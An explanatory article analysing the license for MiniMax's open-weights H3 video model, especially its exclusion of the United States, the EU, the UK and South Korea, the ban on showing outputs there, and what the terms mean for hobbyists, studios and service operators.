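# The MiniMax H3 license and its exclusion of the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea

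## What did MiniMax release, and under what license?

MiniMax H3 is an AI model that generates short video clips with sound. Its developer, the Shanghai AI company MiniMax, announced it at the end of July 2026 and a few days later published its weights, the trained numerical parameters that make the model work. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The MiniMax H3 Community License Agreement (the H3 license) governs what people may lawfully do with the files, and it grants no rights in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

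*MiniMax，拼命游过斩杀线*, a Chinese business commentary (巨潮WAVE, 2026), dates the launch of H3 to July 31; other accounts give July 30, probably because of time zones. At launch, H3 ran only on hosted servers, and MiniMax promised that the weights would follow within days. The license took effect on August 2, according to *MiniMax H3 Open Source Weights*, a guide by Atlas Cloud, which sells online access to H3 and other models. The weights became available on August 3.

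Nine chip makers (seven Chinese firms, including Huawei, plus AMD and Intel) had their hardware ready for H3 that same day, according to Caijing's *MiniMax H3正式开源，华为昇腾、AMD、HuggingFace、ComfyUI等芯片厂商、开发社区Day 0适配* (2026). ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Open Weights Land With Native ComfyUI Support* (2026) describes two sets of files: MiniMax's own and a version repackaged for ComfyUI, a program that many people use to run image and video models on their own computers.

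### The model

H3 makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds at 24 frames a second and generates stereo sound together with the picture. According to the model card, the technical description that accompanies the files, a user can start a clip with only a text prompt, or supply the first frame, the last frame or both. Alternatively, the user can provide reference material (up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, with a maximum of twelve files in total) and ask for a new shot with the same person, object or voice. Characters can speak, with stable results in eleven languages.

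The core of the system is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, with 33 billion parameters. About 13 billion of these are in branches whose results a user can compute once and store, so someone who only wants to generate video doesn't need to load them. This also reduces the download. Atlas Cloud counted 498 gigabytes in MiniMax's full repository, but only 42.5 gigabytes in the smallest set of files that will do one kind of task. ComfyUI's developers say the system can run on a consumer graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory if the computer's ordinary memory can hold the rest. Atlas Cloud repeated this claim without testing it. If it is even roughly right, the license affects hobbyists at home as well as companies.

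Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ranks video models by the votes of people who compare their clips. At release, H3 ranked first in video editing and second in text-to-video, behind Google's Gemini Omni Flash, according to 박 (2026), *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한*, published by the Korean outlet iNews24. It ranked third in image-to-video, behind the Google model and Seedance 2.0. On August 4, it led the ranking for editing video with sound by 93 points and was the only model in the top seven with open weights, according to Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License*. These rankings are from one week in the summer of 2026 and change with every vote, but they explain why people cared about the license, because developers who wanted to edit video on their own machines had nothing comparable to download.

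### What is in the download

The full H3 system has three parts, and MiniMax released one of them.

H3-Context-IR first turns the user's prompt and reference files into a much longer, structured description. In an example from MiniMax's model card, the description of a ten-second scene on the bridge of a starship has two shots, with a cut at four and a half seconds, and separate passages for the ship's hum and the orchestral score. H3-Base then generates picture and sound from that description at 768p (the shorter side of the frame is 768 pixels). Finally, H3-Regenerate-2K feeds the 768p clip and the original material back into the base model, which makes the clip again at higher resolution. Because the model has the original material as well as the clip, it can restore small lettering that an ordinary upscaler would have to infer from the clip alone.

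Only H3-Base is on Hugging Face. MiniMax withheld H3-Context-IR because it depends on several other models and services that run on the company's servers. MiniMax describes the 2K stage as too complex to release yet and intends to publish it once it is ready. Developers can pay to use both over the internet through a hosted API. They can also write their own substitute for H3-Context-IR using MiniMax's prompting guides, though MiniMax calls the original critical to the quality of the result.

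The July rankings came out before the weights did, so voters presumably saw clips from the full hosted system, and anyone running H3-Base alone should expect weaker results. MiniMax's method for making 2K video uses a locally installed H3-Base for the middle step, between two calls to the company's servers. Anyone who follows it is subject to both the H3 license for the weights and MiniMax's service terms for the rest.

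The downloadable model also differs from the one MiniMax originally trained. Video generators commonly run twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference so that the clip follows the prompt more closely. MiniMax *distilled* H3, training it to reach the exaggerated result in a single run. This makes generation faster but further training harder. In *Request for pre-distillation / base H3 weights*, a thread on the model's discussion board, the user muchov objected that additional training can make the model's behavior drift and can partly undo the distillation. Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI, offers the undistilled weights to paying customers on its Enterprise plan. It announced in late August that it had become the only official reseller of commercial H3 licenses.

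H3 processes text with Qwen3-VL-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That model is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license with no territorial limits.

### Open weights and open source

A license to model weights is much like a software license, in that the developer permits certain uses of the files and attaches conditions. In the license for its earlier language model M2.5, MiniMax (2026) set terms for "use, reproduction, distribution and modification of the Model Materials", which covers most of what anyone does with a model. Permission is a legal requirement, not a technical one, so the downloaded files work the same without it.

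*Open weights* means that people are technically able to download and run the trained parameters, whatever the license allows. MiniMax's *Q&A About License*, a document in the H3 repository, explains that the company can enforce safeguards on its hosted API because it operates the servers, whereas people who have the weights can deploy, modify and pass on the model independently.

*Open source* is a stricter term than "open weights". The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition, requires a license that lets anyone use, change and share the software for any purpose, without discrimination against persons, groups or fields of work. For AI systems, it also asks for the code and detailed information about the training data. Atlas Cloud notes that the initiative has not approved the H3 license and that MiniMax has published neither its training data nor its training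 recipe. The conditions on commercial use and the territorial exclusion would disqualify H3 in any case. MiniMax still uses the phrase "open-source release" in the model card, and Caijing's headline uses the Chinese equivalent. "Open weights" is the accurate description, although some developers have disputed even the word "open".

### The license where it applies

Atlas Cloud has published the most detailed reading of the license, section by section. It sells hosted access, so it benefits if the license deters readers from using the weights themselves, and its advice deserves some caution. Its quotations look accurate, since its definition of the excluded territories matches, word for word, the one a Hugging Face user copied out in *People in the United States of America can't use this model* (Shinku).

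Outside the four territories, people may use, copy, modify and distribute the H3 Works, the license's term for the model and its software, algorithms and weights. They own the Model Derivatives they create, such as a version of H3 trained further on a company's products. MiniMax claims no rights in the Outputs, the clips that users generate, and under the license Outputs do not count as Model Derivatives. Anyone who distributes the model must include the license and a notice file and mark any files they have changed.

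Commercial use is free for companies whose commercial products and services bring in $20 million a year or less. Companies above that threshold need prior written authorization from MiniMax (section IV.1). Atlas Cloud reads the threshold as applying to a company's revenue, not its use of H3, so a studio with $30 million in annual sales would need authorization even to make a single clip for a client.

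Companies of any size must also display the name "MiniMax H3" prominently in the user interface of a commercial product that uses the model (section IV.2). Atlas Cloud thinks an advertisement made with H3 doesn't have to carry the name, since a film has no user interface, but it presents this as its own interpretation. The license encourages, but does not require, the line "Powered by MiniMax H3" and a label that marks content as AI-generated.

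The free tier is less certain than it looked in August. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), a help page last updated on September 1, says that anyone who runs MiniMax models locally for commercial work needs a paid license. It mentions no exemption for H3 users with revenue below $20 million, though it does mention one for MiniMax's music model, whose license has the same threshold. MiniMax may have changed the H3 terms after Atlas Cloud read them in early August, or Comfy, which sells the licenses, may have described the requirement too broadly. A small company should check whether the August terms are still in force before relying on them or buying a license that they granted for free.

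Section V.3 bars the use of H3 or its Outputs "to improve any other artificial intelligence model". The obvious target is a competitor who trains a rival video model on H3 clips, but the wording also covers a robotics team that trains a vision system on them. The license still allows further training of H3 itself.

People who offer H3 to others have the heaviest duties. They must build safeguards against abuse, test them and review them periodically, set up a channel for reports, and suspend users who repeatedly break the rules (section V.5). They must also bind their users to the license's restrictions, including an appendix of prohibited uses such as infringing other people's intellectual property. Atlas Cloud considers this work a greater burden than paying for computing power when running a service on the weights.

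MiniMax provides the model as is, without any warranty against infringement of others' rights. Users must defend and compensate MiniMax if a third party brings a claim over what they did with the model. MiniMax's API customers get more protection, because the company agrees in its API terms to defend them against patent and copyright claims, subject to conditions and a cap. That protection does not cover claims over trademarks or a person's likeness.

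The licensor is Nanonoble Pte. Ltd.; "Pte. Ltd." is the usual ending for the name of a private company in Singapore. Hong Kong law governs the agreement, and Hong Kong's courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. MiniMax (2025) had already named Nanonoble as the contracting company in the subscription terms for its paid services. MiniMax (2026) also named it as the provider of MiniMax-M3, MiniMax's last major model before H3, in the public summary of training data that EU law requires of companies offering general-purpose AI models there. According to the summary, M3 entered the EU market on June 1, 2026. Two months later, Nanonoble licensed H3 everywhere except the EU and three other territories.

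## What does the license prohibit in the four territories?

Two provisions of the H3 license create the exclusion. Section II grants rights only outside the four territories, so nobody inside them receives any. Section V.4 bars people who accept the license elsewhere from using the model, or showing clips they made with it, in the four territories. Atlas Cloud points out that most coverage discussed only the first provision. The second has wider effects because it restricts what a studio in Singapore or Tokyo can do with a finished video.

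### The list and the grant

Section I.5 names four "Excluded Territories": the United States, the EU, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Section I.3, as quoted by Atlas Cloud, defines the "Applicable Territory" as the whole world "excluding the Excluded Territories". The exclusion covers thirty countries because the EU has 27 members, although Atlas Cloud's headline refers to four countries. Norway and Switzerland are outside the EU, so they are in the Applicable Territory, as are Canada, Japan and China.

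The four territories are the only places where the license grants nothing, but readers who start with MiniMax's Q&A could easily think the opposite. The first question there is why the open-weight license is "currently limited to" these territories. The answer makes the company's meaning clear.

Section II grants the rights to use, copy, modify and distribute the H3 Works for the Applicable Territory only. In the same section, MiniMax undertakes to "continuously evaluate the applicable laws" and invites people in the excluded regions to ask for a separate license. MiniMax describes its position in the Q&A as "not yet" rather than "not ever". This statement of intent has no date and doesn't allow anyone in the four territories to use the weights in the meantime. When a developer in the license discussion asked for a realistic timeline, MiniMax's representative replied with a link to the application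 form.

### A missing permission and a promise

A copyright license is permission to do things that would otherwise infringe the owner's rights. Because section II grants nothing for the United States, someone in Ohio who downloads H3 is in roughly the same position as if MiniMax had put the files online with no license. The missing permission matters mainly if copyright protects the weights, in which case copying them without permission is infringement even if the person never read the license.

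Section V.4, by contrast, is a promise that people make by accepting the license. They agree not to "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" the H3 Works "or any of their Outputs or results" outside the Applicable Territory. If a studio in Singapore accepts the license to use H3 at home and then breaks this promise, it breaches the contract, even if it infringes nobody's copyright.

Atlas Cloud gives two examples of what it calls "unauthorized" use. In one, a company runs H3 on a rented graphics processor in Frankfurt. In the other, a company lawfully makes an advertisement with H3 in Singapore, then runs the ad in Berlin. The company in Frankfurt has no permission to run the model there and also breaks its promise. The company that shows its ad in Berlin only breaks its promise, since playing a video doesn't copy the model and MiniMax claims no rights in the video.

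By contrast, Section II gives the person in Ohio no permission, but it isn't obvious that V.4 binds them. A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who will only ever use the model in Ohio gets nothing in return for agreeing to the H3 license. Their main legal risk comes from using the model without permission.

MiniMax plausibly wanted both provisions because neither is enough alone. A limit on the grant is enforceable only if there is an underlying legal right, and MiniMax has disclaimed any such right in clips. A promise doesn't require that right, but it binds only the people who made it.

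Exhibit A, the appendix of prohibited uses, repeats the territorial ban as its first item. The repetition matters mainly for services built on H3, since it adds nothing for someone who has already accepted section V.4. For example, a company in Singapore that builds a video app on H3 must bind its users to the protections in section V and Exhibit A (section V.2), and the easiest way to do that is to copy the appendix into its own terms of use. The app's customers, who may never have heard of the H3 license, then agree to the territorial ban too. The company must also suspend users who repeatedly break the rules, presumably including a customer who keeps using the app in Paris to generate videos.

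### Running, copying, changing and sharing the model

The five verbs in V.4 apply to both the model and the clips. For the model, the clearest case is "use". Someone who generates a clip on their own graphics card in Manchester is using the H3 Works in an excluded territory, and so is a company that runs the model on a server there. This is true whatever the clip shows, even if no one else sees it.

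"Reproduce" means copy, and downloading the model makes a copy. People can do this without noticing. The MiniMax model card gives commands for downloading the files to a folder, but users of Diffusers, a popular software library for running image and video models, don't need them because the library downloads the components it needs when the user loads the model. A developer in Seoul who runs the short example from H3's page therefore copies many gigabytes of weights before generating anything. Backing up the files or moving them to a second computer also makes a copy.

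Comfy, the official reseller, says on its help page that open weights "let anyone download the models and start creating", without mentioning the four territories. This is technically possible, but an American reader could wrongly take it to mean that the public license allows the download. Comfy also sells separate licenses, which it describes as available globally.

"Modify" covers fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new material. MiniMax published the complete weights partly so that people could do this, but the H3 license doesn't allow a developer in Paris to do it. "Modify" also covers smaller changes, such as shrinking the model to fit a cheaper graphics card. According to Atlas Cloud, the main file in the versions prepared for ComfyUI takes up 66 gigabytes at full precision, and 21 gigabytes with the unneeded parameters removed and the remaining numbers stored less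 precisely. Making a similar version at home in Paris would count as modifying the H3 Works.

A developer who fine-tunes H3 in Tokyo owns the new model under section VI.1 but still can't use it in Paris. Atlas Cloud reads the territorial limits as applying to the developer and to customers of any service built on the new model. This seems right, because the new model normally contains most of H3, so anyone who runs it is also running H3.

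"Distribute" covers giving the files to someone else, whether on a hard drive, inside a product or through a mirror (a site that offers its own copy for download). The license allows mirrors in the Applicable Territory as long as everyone who receives the model also receives the license. Copies spread quickly. The ComfyUI version alone is a 343-gigabyte repository, and the Hugging Face user Xdp99 has reposted MiniMax's model card.

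Hosting a mirror of the weights on a server in Virginia clearly breaches V.4 if the operator has accepted the license. A public mirror in Japan is harder to judge, because if someone in Texas downloads the weights, the operator has arguably distributed them in Texas. A cautious operator would therefore have to block visitors from the thirty excluded countries. Including the license with the weights would inform downloaders of the exclusion but wouldn't prevent the transfer.

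MiniMax doesn't appear to block downloads from the excluded countries. One commenter in the license discussion on its Hugging Face page observed that nothing stops people there from downloading the model. This doesn't violate V.4, which binds licensees, not MiniMax. But it would be awkward for MiniMax to object to a mirror that is as open as its own page.

The last verb, "display", fits videos better than model weights, and the license is most unusual in its treatment of videos.

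### Why the ban on Outputs reaches furthest

Under V.4, the territorial limit still applies after a clip is finished, even in places where no one has a copy of the weights. A developer can choose which computer runs H3 but has much less control over where the finished clip goes. A client might email it to a colleague, a television channel might buy it, or someone might post it online where people in Chicago watch it.

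The five verbs all cover ordinary uses of video. An editor in London who trims a clip made in Singapore is modifying an Output. Sending the new version to an office in Dublin is distributing it, and playing it to a customer there is displaying it. Taken literally, the license prohibits a licensee from doing any of this, even if the clip is harmless or makes up only a few seconds of a longer film.

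Under the license, a studio in Singapore could run the weights on its own computers and make a commercial in Korean, but it couldn't show the commercial in South Korea. Atlas Cloud similarly says that an agency that produced the same ad in several languages on its own hardware could not lawfully run any of the versions in the EU or the United States.

Posting a clip on a public website is the most common case and one of the least certain. A person in Tokyo who uploads an H3 clip to a worldwide video platform makes it visible in all four territories. On a strict reading, that is display outside the Applicable Territory, and the only safe course is to block viewers in those territories. On a narrower reading, V.4 concerns where the licensee acts, so the person in Tokyo displays the clip in Tokyo. The wording that Atlas Cloud quotes doesn't settle which reading is correct. The ban expressly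 covers Outputs, which supports the strict reading, but that reading would put a great many ordinary users in breach.

The phrase "or results" broadens the ban further, at least as written. MiniMax probably meant it to cover anything the model produces. A lawyer reading it literally could argue that it includes a still frame in a magazine or the model's test scores.

Under section VI.4, "MiniMax claims no rights over the Outputs you generate." This is compatible with section V.4, which restricts where users can show their clips. MiniMax can't object to a clip as its owner, so it can't, for example, demand a share of a film's revenue on the ground that H3 generated the images. But it can object as the other party to a contract, because the user agreed in advance to keep the clip out of certain places.

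The difference matters when a clip changes hands, for example if the Singapore studio sells its commercial to a broadcaster in Germany that has never accepted the H3 license. MiniMax has no rights in the clip to assert against the broadcaster, and the broadcaster has promised MiniMax nothing. MiniMax's complaint would be against the studio, for distributing an Output in the EU. The rest of VI.4 does not help the studio, since it makes the user and the user's customers "entirely responsible" for Outputs and any later use of them.

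Whether the ban applies to a clip also depends on how someone made it. The H3 license governs the downloadable weights, so it doesn't cover clips from MiniMax's hosted API, which MiniMax offers worldwide. Putting a clip on a billboard in Berlin would breach V.4 if it came from a local copy but not if it came from the API, even if the same prompt produced both versions and no viewer could tell them apart. Atlas Cloud imagines a client's lawyer in the United States who rejects a finished ad after reading the H3 license. The lawyer is right if the agency ran the weights itself and wrong if it used the API. Atlas Cloud advises agencies to record the date, the model and the terms under which they generated each clip they deliver. Atlas Cloud sells API access, but the advice is sensible because the clip itself carries no reliable sign of its origin.

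Clips made partly with the downloaded weights and partly on MiniMax's servers are harder to classify. In MiniMax's method for making 2K video, the downloaded weights are used only for the middle step, but the finished clip is probably still an Output under the H3 license. MiniMax's servers automatically check the material along the way, but MiniMax states in the model card that these checks don't change the user's obligations under the license, particularly the restrictions on use.

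Short accounts of the exclusion leave out most of this. 박 reported for iNews24 that people in most countries can download, use, copy, modify and distribute H3 under the public license, whereas those in the four territories need separate approval. This summarizes the grant accurately but doesn't mention Outputs. MiniMax's Q&A doesn't mention them either. There, MiniMax explains the exclusion by saying that it loses control once other people can run and modify the weights. That explanation fits a ban on running the model in Berlin much better than a ban on showing a harmless cartoon made with H3 there.

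### Research, private and noncommercial use

Atlas Cloud's two readings of the license list no exception for research, private use or noncommercial use, and the quoted words of V.4 apply regardless of the user's purpose. By contrast, the duty to display the name "MiniMax H3" applies to commercial products, and the $20 million threshold applies to revenue from commercial products and services, so MiniMax's drafters evidently chose not to limit V.4 to commercial use.

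In the license discussion, a user asked MiniMax whether people in the excluded territories really need a formal license "just to post research outputs", and why the application form was on a third-party website. MiniMax replied that the form would move to its own domain very soon, but didn't address the question about research. Another developer complained that much of the open-model community could not lawfully download, run or modify H3, or even use its outputs, without a separate license. MiniMax's representative encouraged the developer to apply for one and did not dispute this reading of the terms.

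As the license is written, a researcher in Edinburgh who wants to test whether software can detect H3 videos has no permission to download or run the model. A colleague in Tokyo may do both, but would break the promise in V.4 by playing clips made with the model at a conference in Vienna. The colleague could instead show clips generated through the API. That would be a somewhat different experiment, because the API runs the full system and the researchers may care most about what people can make with the weights alone.

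A country's copyright law may allow some copying without the owner's permission, as fair use sometimes does in the United States. A researcher there might be able to use such an exception to defend against an infringement claim. The exception would not necessarily excuse someone who had accepted the license and then broken V.4, because the claim would then be for breach of contract.

### The list since August

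There is no public sign that MiniMax changed the list of territories or the wording of V.4 between August and early December 2026. In its Q&A, the company promised to keep reviewing the list and to announce any changes to the license "instead of making silent updates". If it has kept that promise, the August terms still stand.

The best evidence from the autumn comes from a different model, H3-Image, which MiniMax released on November 10. It generates and edits still images, and its weights are also on Hugging Face. Its community license allows use only outside the United States, the EU, the UK and South Korea, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026). Since MiniMax kept all four exclusions three months after releasing H3, it probably had not quietly reopened the video model to any of these places in the meantime. MiniMax had justified the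 original exclusion by arguing that video models face more complicated regulation than models for text or code, so applying the same list to an image model suggests that it was extending the policy beyond video.

This evidence is indirect and concerns the list more than the details. H3-Image has its own license, and EconoTimes reports only where people may use the model, not whether they may show its images in the four territories. The mismatch between Comfy's September help page and the August terms is another reason not to rely too heavily on MiniMax's silence. Readers who need the exact wording can check the LICENSE file itself. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to each file, which shows whether MiniMax has edited the license since August 2. It is also worth saving a copy of the version that came with the download.

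## Whom does the exclusion cover, and what counts as deployment?

The H3 license's exclusion depends on where someone uses the model. Section V.4 bars licensees from using H3 or its clips outside the Applicable Territory, and the definitions of the territories mention neither citizenship nor residence. In the license discussion, however, MiniMax invited "US-based persons looking to deploy MiniMax-H3" to apply for a license and made the same offer to persons "based in" the other three excluded regions. That sounds like a rule about where people live. Such a rule would exclude an American who downloads and uses H3 during a week in Tokyo, while the territorial restriction in the license would not.

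Some of the news coverage suggested a third rule, based on nationality. The Chinese portal ifeng ran a headline on August 3 saying that MiniMax H3 bans "Americans", although the article under it correctly lists the excluded places. The trade site CBINEWS wrote the next day that MiniMax had excluded "users" of the four territories, which could mean citizens, residents or anyone there at the time. The Korean report by 박 is closer to the license, since it describes what people must do *in* the named countries and regions. No clause that anyone has quoted depends on nationality, so an American living in Osaka has the same rights under the license as a Japanese resident.

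### Who "you" are

The H3 license defines its terms in section I, which has at least eleven items. Atlas Cloud cites four of these items in its two readings but quotes no definition of "you", "third party", "user", "deploy" or "deployment". The license may still define some of these words. MiniMax's model card refers to "the Licensee's obligations", and a capital letter in a legal document usually marks a defined term.

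The best available guide to MiniMax's definitions is the license for Hunyuan Image 3.0, an image model from another Chinese company (Tencent, 2025). The known H3 clauses follow it closely. Its territorial ban has the same five verbs in the same order as section V.4 of the H3 license, and it also covers "results" as well as Outputs. Both licenses put the territorial ban first in an appendix of prohibited uses. MiniMax probably worked from Tencent's text or a common source, so Tencent's definitions are a reasonable guess at MiniMax's, but only a guess.

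Tencent defines "Licensee" or "You" as any natural person or legal entity that exercises the rights in the license or uses the model for any purpose. The definition covers hobbyists as well as film studios, and it doesn't depend on where they live or are registered. MiniMax also seems to count hobbyists as licensees. According to Atlas Cloud, when a developer asked what someone without a company should enter in the application form's mandatory "Company Name" field, MiniMax answered "Personal/None".

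An employee who downloads the model at work may bind their employer to the license. In a 2025 license for an earlier model, MiniMax defined "you" to include an employer or other entity on whose behalf a person acts. If the H3 license has a similar definition and a company's engineer in Singapore accepts it at work, V.4 would also bind the company's office in Chicago, even if nobody there had read the license.

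Under Tencent's terms, a person accepts the license by using, copying or displaying any part of the model, without having to click a button. With the same sentence in the H3 license, MiniMax could argue that a person who runs the model in Ohio has accepted V.4 and broken it at the same time. That argument would clearly be weak for Tencent, because a line in capitals at the top of its license states that the agreement "does not apply" in the excluded places. It would be weak for MiniMax too, since the H3 license gives someone in Ohio nothing in return.

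### Third parties, users and Model Derivatives

Tencent's license defines a third party as a person or company that is not under common control with either Tencent or the licensee, so a licensee's subsidiary isn't a third party. Suppose H3's license uses the same definition and an advertising group in Singapore sends the weights to its own London office. The group would not have to supply a copy of the license, because section III.1 requires one only for third parties. But it would still breach V.4, which has no exception for transfers within a company.

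Tencent never defines "user". It refers to "subsequent users", "end users" and "Your users", and relies on the word's ordinary meaning. MiniMax also uses the word in section VI.4, which makes "you and your users" responsible for Outputs. The word plainly covers someone who types prompts into an app built on H3, but it applies much less naturally to someone who only watches the finished clip.

How far the exclusion applies to modified models depends on the definition of Model Derivatives. Tencent's definition covers modifications of the model, works based on it, and any other model trained to perform similarly by transferring patterns from the original's weights or Outputs. Tencent also includes Model Derivatives in its term for the licensed works as a whole. If MiniMax did the same, V.4 would expressly cover a fine-tuned version of H3, so nobody would need to argue that the fine-tuned model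 still contains most of the original.

The part about training on Outputs could matter more. A developer in Tokyo might use thousands of H3 clips to train a small video model that contains none of H3's weights. Under Tencent's definition, the small model would be a derivative, so the developer could not run it in Paris. Section V.3, which bans improving other AI models, probably forbids this training anyway.

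A finished clip is not itself a Model Derivative under either license, so the duties that come with sharing a model don't apply to it.

### What "deploy" means

The word "deploy" comes from MiniMax's explanations and technical documents, where MiniMax uses it in more than one sense. It does not appear in the quoted text of V.4, which uses the five verbs instead.

In the model card, "deployment" means running the model. The instructions for "Local Deployment of H3-Base" cover downloading the weights and starting the model on the user's own hardware, with four graphics processors in the example. In this sense, a person who generates clips alone at home has deployed H3, even without customers or a public website.

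MiniMax's license for M2.7, an earlier model, suggests that "deployment" means something closer to business use, because its definition of commercial use includes the "deployment or provision" of modified versions. Tencent also connects the word with services, in a clause covering licensees who "otherwise deploy" the model to support a product for third parties. A hobbyist who knew only this sense of the word might conclude that MiniMax's invitation to apply was meant for companies and that private use needed no permission.

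That conclusion would be wrong under either sense, because V.4 prohibits more than deployment. Someone who downloads the weights to a disk in Madrid and never runs them has made a copy without deploying anything. Someone who plays an H3 clip at a trade fair there may never have used the model. MiniMax promises in its Q&A to review an applicant's "deployment scenario", which suits a company with a server and a product plan but is a poor fit for a film festival in Madrid that wants to show one short film.

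### Place against residence

The cases below compare the two tests for a person who relies on the public H3 license, with no separate license and no hosted API. "No" in the place column means either that the license doesn't permit the act or that a licensee has promised not to do it. The last column applies only to the place test, because every answer under the residence test is an interpretation of MiniMax's statements.

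| Case | Allowed by place? | Allowed by residence? | Basis of the place answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US citizen living in Japan runs H3 there | Yes | Yes | Text |
| A US resident downloads and runs H3 on a trip to Tokyo | Yes, while in Tokyo | No | Text |
| A Singapore company runs H3 on a rented GPU in Frankfurt | No | Yes | Text |
| A Singapore studio makes a clip at home and shows it in Berlin | No | Yes | Text |
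| An Indian web service makes clips in India for customers in Seoul | No | Unclear, since the company is based in India but the customers are not | Interpretation, though a strong one |
| A London hobbyist runs H3 offline | No | No | Text |
| A US researcher runs H3 in Boston and publishes sample clips | No for running it; unclear for publishing | No for running it; unclear for publishing | Text for running it; interpretation for publishing |
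| A person downloads the file and never runs it | Yes in Tokyo, no in Chicago | Unclear for someone based in the US, since downloading is not deployment | Text, as downloading makes a copy |

The place test is the better reading because the license grants and withholds rights, whereas MiniMax's statements explain who may apply for more. "US-based persons" is also a natural shorthand for people who want to run H3 in the United States, since most of them live there. A residence test would let a foreign company run H3 on servers in Germany, which is hard to reconcile with MiniMax's concern about losing control of the model in places with unsettled rules.

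The Singapore company could still cite the explanations if MiniMax accused it of a breach in Frankfurt. MiniMax published the Q&A alongside the license, and courts sometimes interpret unclear standard terms against the party that wrote them. But V.4 is clear about a server in Frankfurt, so this would be a weak defense. MiniMax would have an equally weak case against the American in Tokyo, because the license grants rights there regardless of where the user lives.

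"Based" is also a hard test to apply to companies. A business might be registered in Delaware, with its managers in Dubai and all of its engineers in Singapore. MiniMax has not explained which of these would determine where the company is based. Under the place test, the engineers may run H3 in Singapore wherever the company is based.

### Harder cases

An American who lives in Japan may run H3 there but not on a visit to Seattle. Bringing a laptop with the weights on it seems to be fine, because possession is not one of the license's five verbs. Automatic backups are riskier. If the laptop copies its files to a data center in Oregon, it reproduces the weights in the United States even while its owner is still in Japan. The license allows an American on a week's trip to Tokyo to generate clips there, but not to show them to friends back in the United States.

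A rented GPU can put the user and the machine in different countries, and the quoted text of V.4 has no rule for which location counts. In practice, another verb in the clause usually applies wherever the "use" takes place. A Singapore company that rents a GPU in Frankfurt has to copy the weights onto it, so it reproduces them in Germany. A developer in London who rents a GPU in Singapore keeps the weights out of the UK, but the clips normally come back to London, where the developer copies and watches them. The location of the "use" would matter only if nothing came back, for example if the developer generated clips for a client in Singapore and left them on a server there. A cautious reader would treat that as use in the UK too, since the developer gives the instructions in London.

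Shinku, the user who copied out the list of excluded territories, also asked how the exclusion could work when Hugging Face is in the United States. Another user replied with a link to MiniMax's Q&A, which satisfied Shinku, although the Q&A does not discuss hosting. MiniMax needs no license from itself, so it can host its own model anywhere. When someone in Jakarta downloads the weights, the copy relevant to the exclusion is the one they receive in Jakarta.

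Developers usually share fine-tuned models by uploading them to Hugging Face. Someone in Tokyo who does this with a version of H3 may be placing a copy on an American server and distributing it from there, which V.4 forbids on a strict reading. MiniMax presumably did not intend this, since the license allows people to share modified versions and H3 itself is hosted on Hugging Face, but the quoted text contains no exception.

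A company in Mumbai that runs H3 as a web service and sells a clip to a customer in Seoul has sent an Output to South Korea. The company could argue that V.4 concerns only where the licensee acts, and that it acted in India. That argument is less convincing than it would be for a clip on a public website, because the company knowingly accepted a customer in an excluded territory. The customer may also be "using" H3 in Seoul by typing prompts into a browser. Tencent's license supports that view, since it counts use through a hosted service as use of the model.

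The main legal problem for the researcher in Boston is having no permission to copy or run H3. Publishing the clips would probably add to that problem only if the researcher had accepted the license, for example during an earlier stay in Tokyo.

*Only downloading.* A person in Chicago who downloads the files out of curiosity makes an unlicensed copy, but if nobody runs it, it produces no clips and MiniMax is very unlikely to notice. CBINEWS reported that some users could no longer download MiniMax H3 normally. The earlier ifeng article reports only that Americans complained that they "can't even download" it, and CBINEWS may have mistaken a complaint about the license for a technical fault.

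### The duty to pass the restrictions on

Anyone who builds a service on H3 takes on responsibility for other people's conduct. According to Atlas Cloud's summary of the terms, a licensee must bind downstream users to section V and Exhibit A (section V.2) and give a copy of the license to third parties who receive the model or use products related to it (section III.1). A link at the bottom of a web page might satisfy III.1 but probably not V.2, because customers must agree to the restrictions, not just be able to read them. Tencent's own license makes this explicit by requiring that the restrictions be "an enforceable provision" in the agreement with customers and that later users also receive notice of them.

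MiniMax's duty to pass on license terms appears to go further than Tencent's. Tencent requires licensees to pass on 5(a) and 5(b) of its rules of use, but not 5(c), which contains its ban on Outputs outside the permitted territory. Tencent's appendix still gives customers a territorial limit, but only on use of the model and its derivatives. The duty in section V.2 of the H3 license covers section V in general, including the ban on Outputs in V.4. If Atlas Cloud's summary is accurate, a user in Jakarta who makes a birthday video with an H3 app has to promise not to send it to a cousin in Manchester.

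Even if the company in Mumbai used its terms of use to make every customer promise to stay outside the four territories, it would itself breach V.4 each time it knowingly delivered a clip to Seoul, so it would have to refuse those orders. Under the place test, it should check where each customer is at the time, most easily from the internet address, although a customer can disguise that with a VPN (a service that routes traffic through another country). The company would then serve a Korean on holiday in Thailand but refuse an Indian on a business trip to Seoul. If it checked billing addresses instead, it would be applying the residence test and would get both customers wrong.

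The duty probably ends with the people who use the app. Suppose an agency in Delhi uses the app to make an advertisement and delivers it to a shoe company. The shoe company receives an Output, which is neither the model nor a Model Derivative, so the company doesn't need a copy of the license under III.1. Calling the company a "downstream user" under V.2 would read the term too broadly, since by the same logic everyone who watched the advertisement would need a contract. The agency is still bound by its own promise and should keep the advertisement out of the four territories, most simply by limiting where the shoe company may run it. The quoted clauses don't expressly require the agency to impose that limit.

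Developers of modified models have the same duties. In the license discussion, the creator of Sulpur 2, an "uncensored" version of the video model LTX 2.3, asked whether the license allowed fine-tuning H3 on similar content and offering the result on a website, with filters to keep the content legal. MiniMax's representative answered other questions in the thread but not this one. Besides filters, the license would require the site to have binding terms for its users, a channel for reports and a way to block visitors from the four territories, and its content would have to comply with the rest of Exhibit A.

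A commercial license from Comfy, the official reseller, would not remove these problems for a web service. It covers client work and products that a company builds with H3, but not "inference-as-a-service", which means running the model for others on request. A company that wants to serve customers in Seoul from its own copy of the weights therefore has to ask MiniMax directly. According to 박, MiniMax will consider both the intended use of the model and how the applicant plans to distribute it.

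## How can someone in an excluded territory still use H3?

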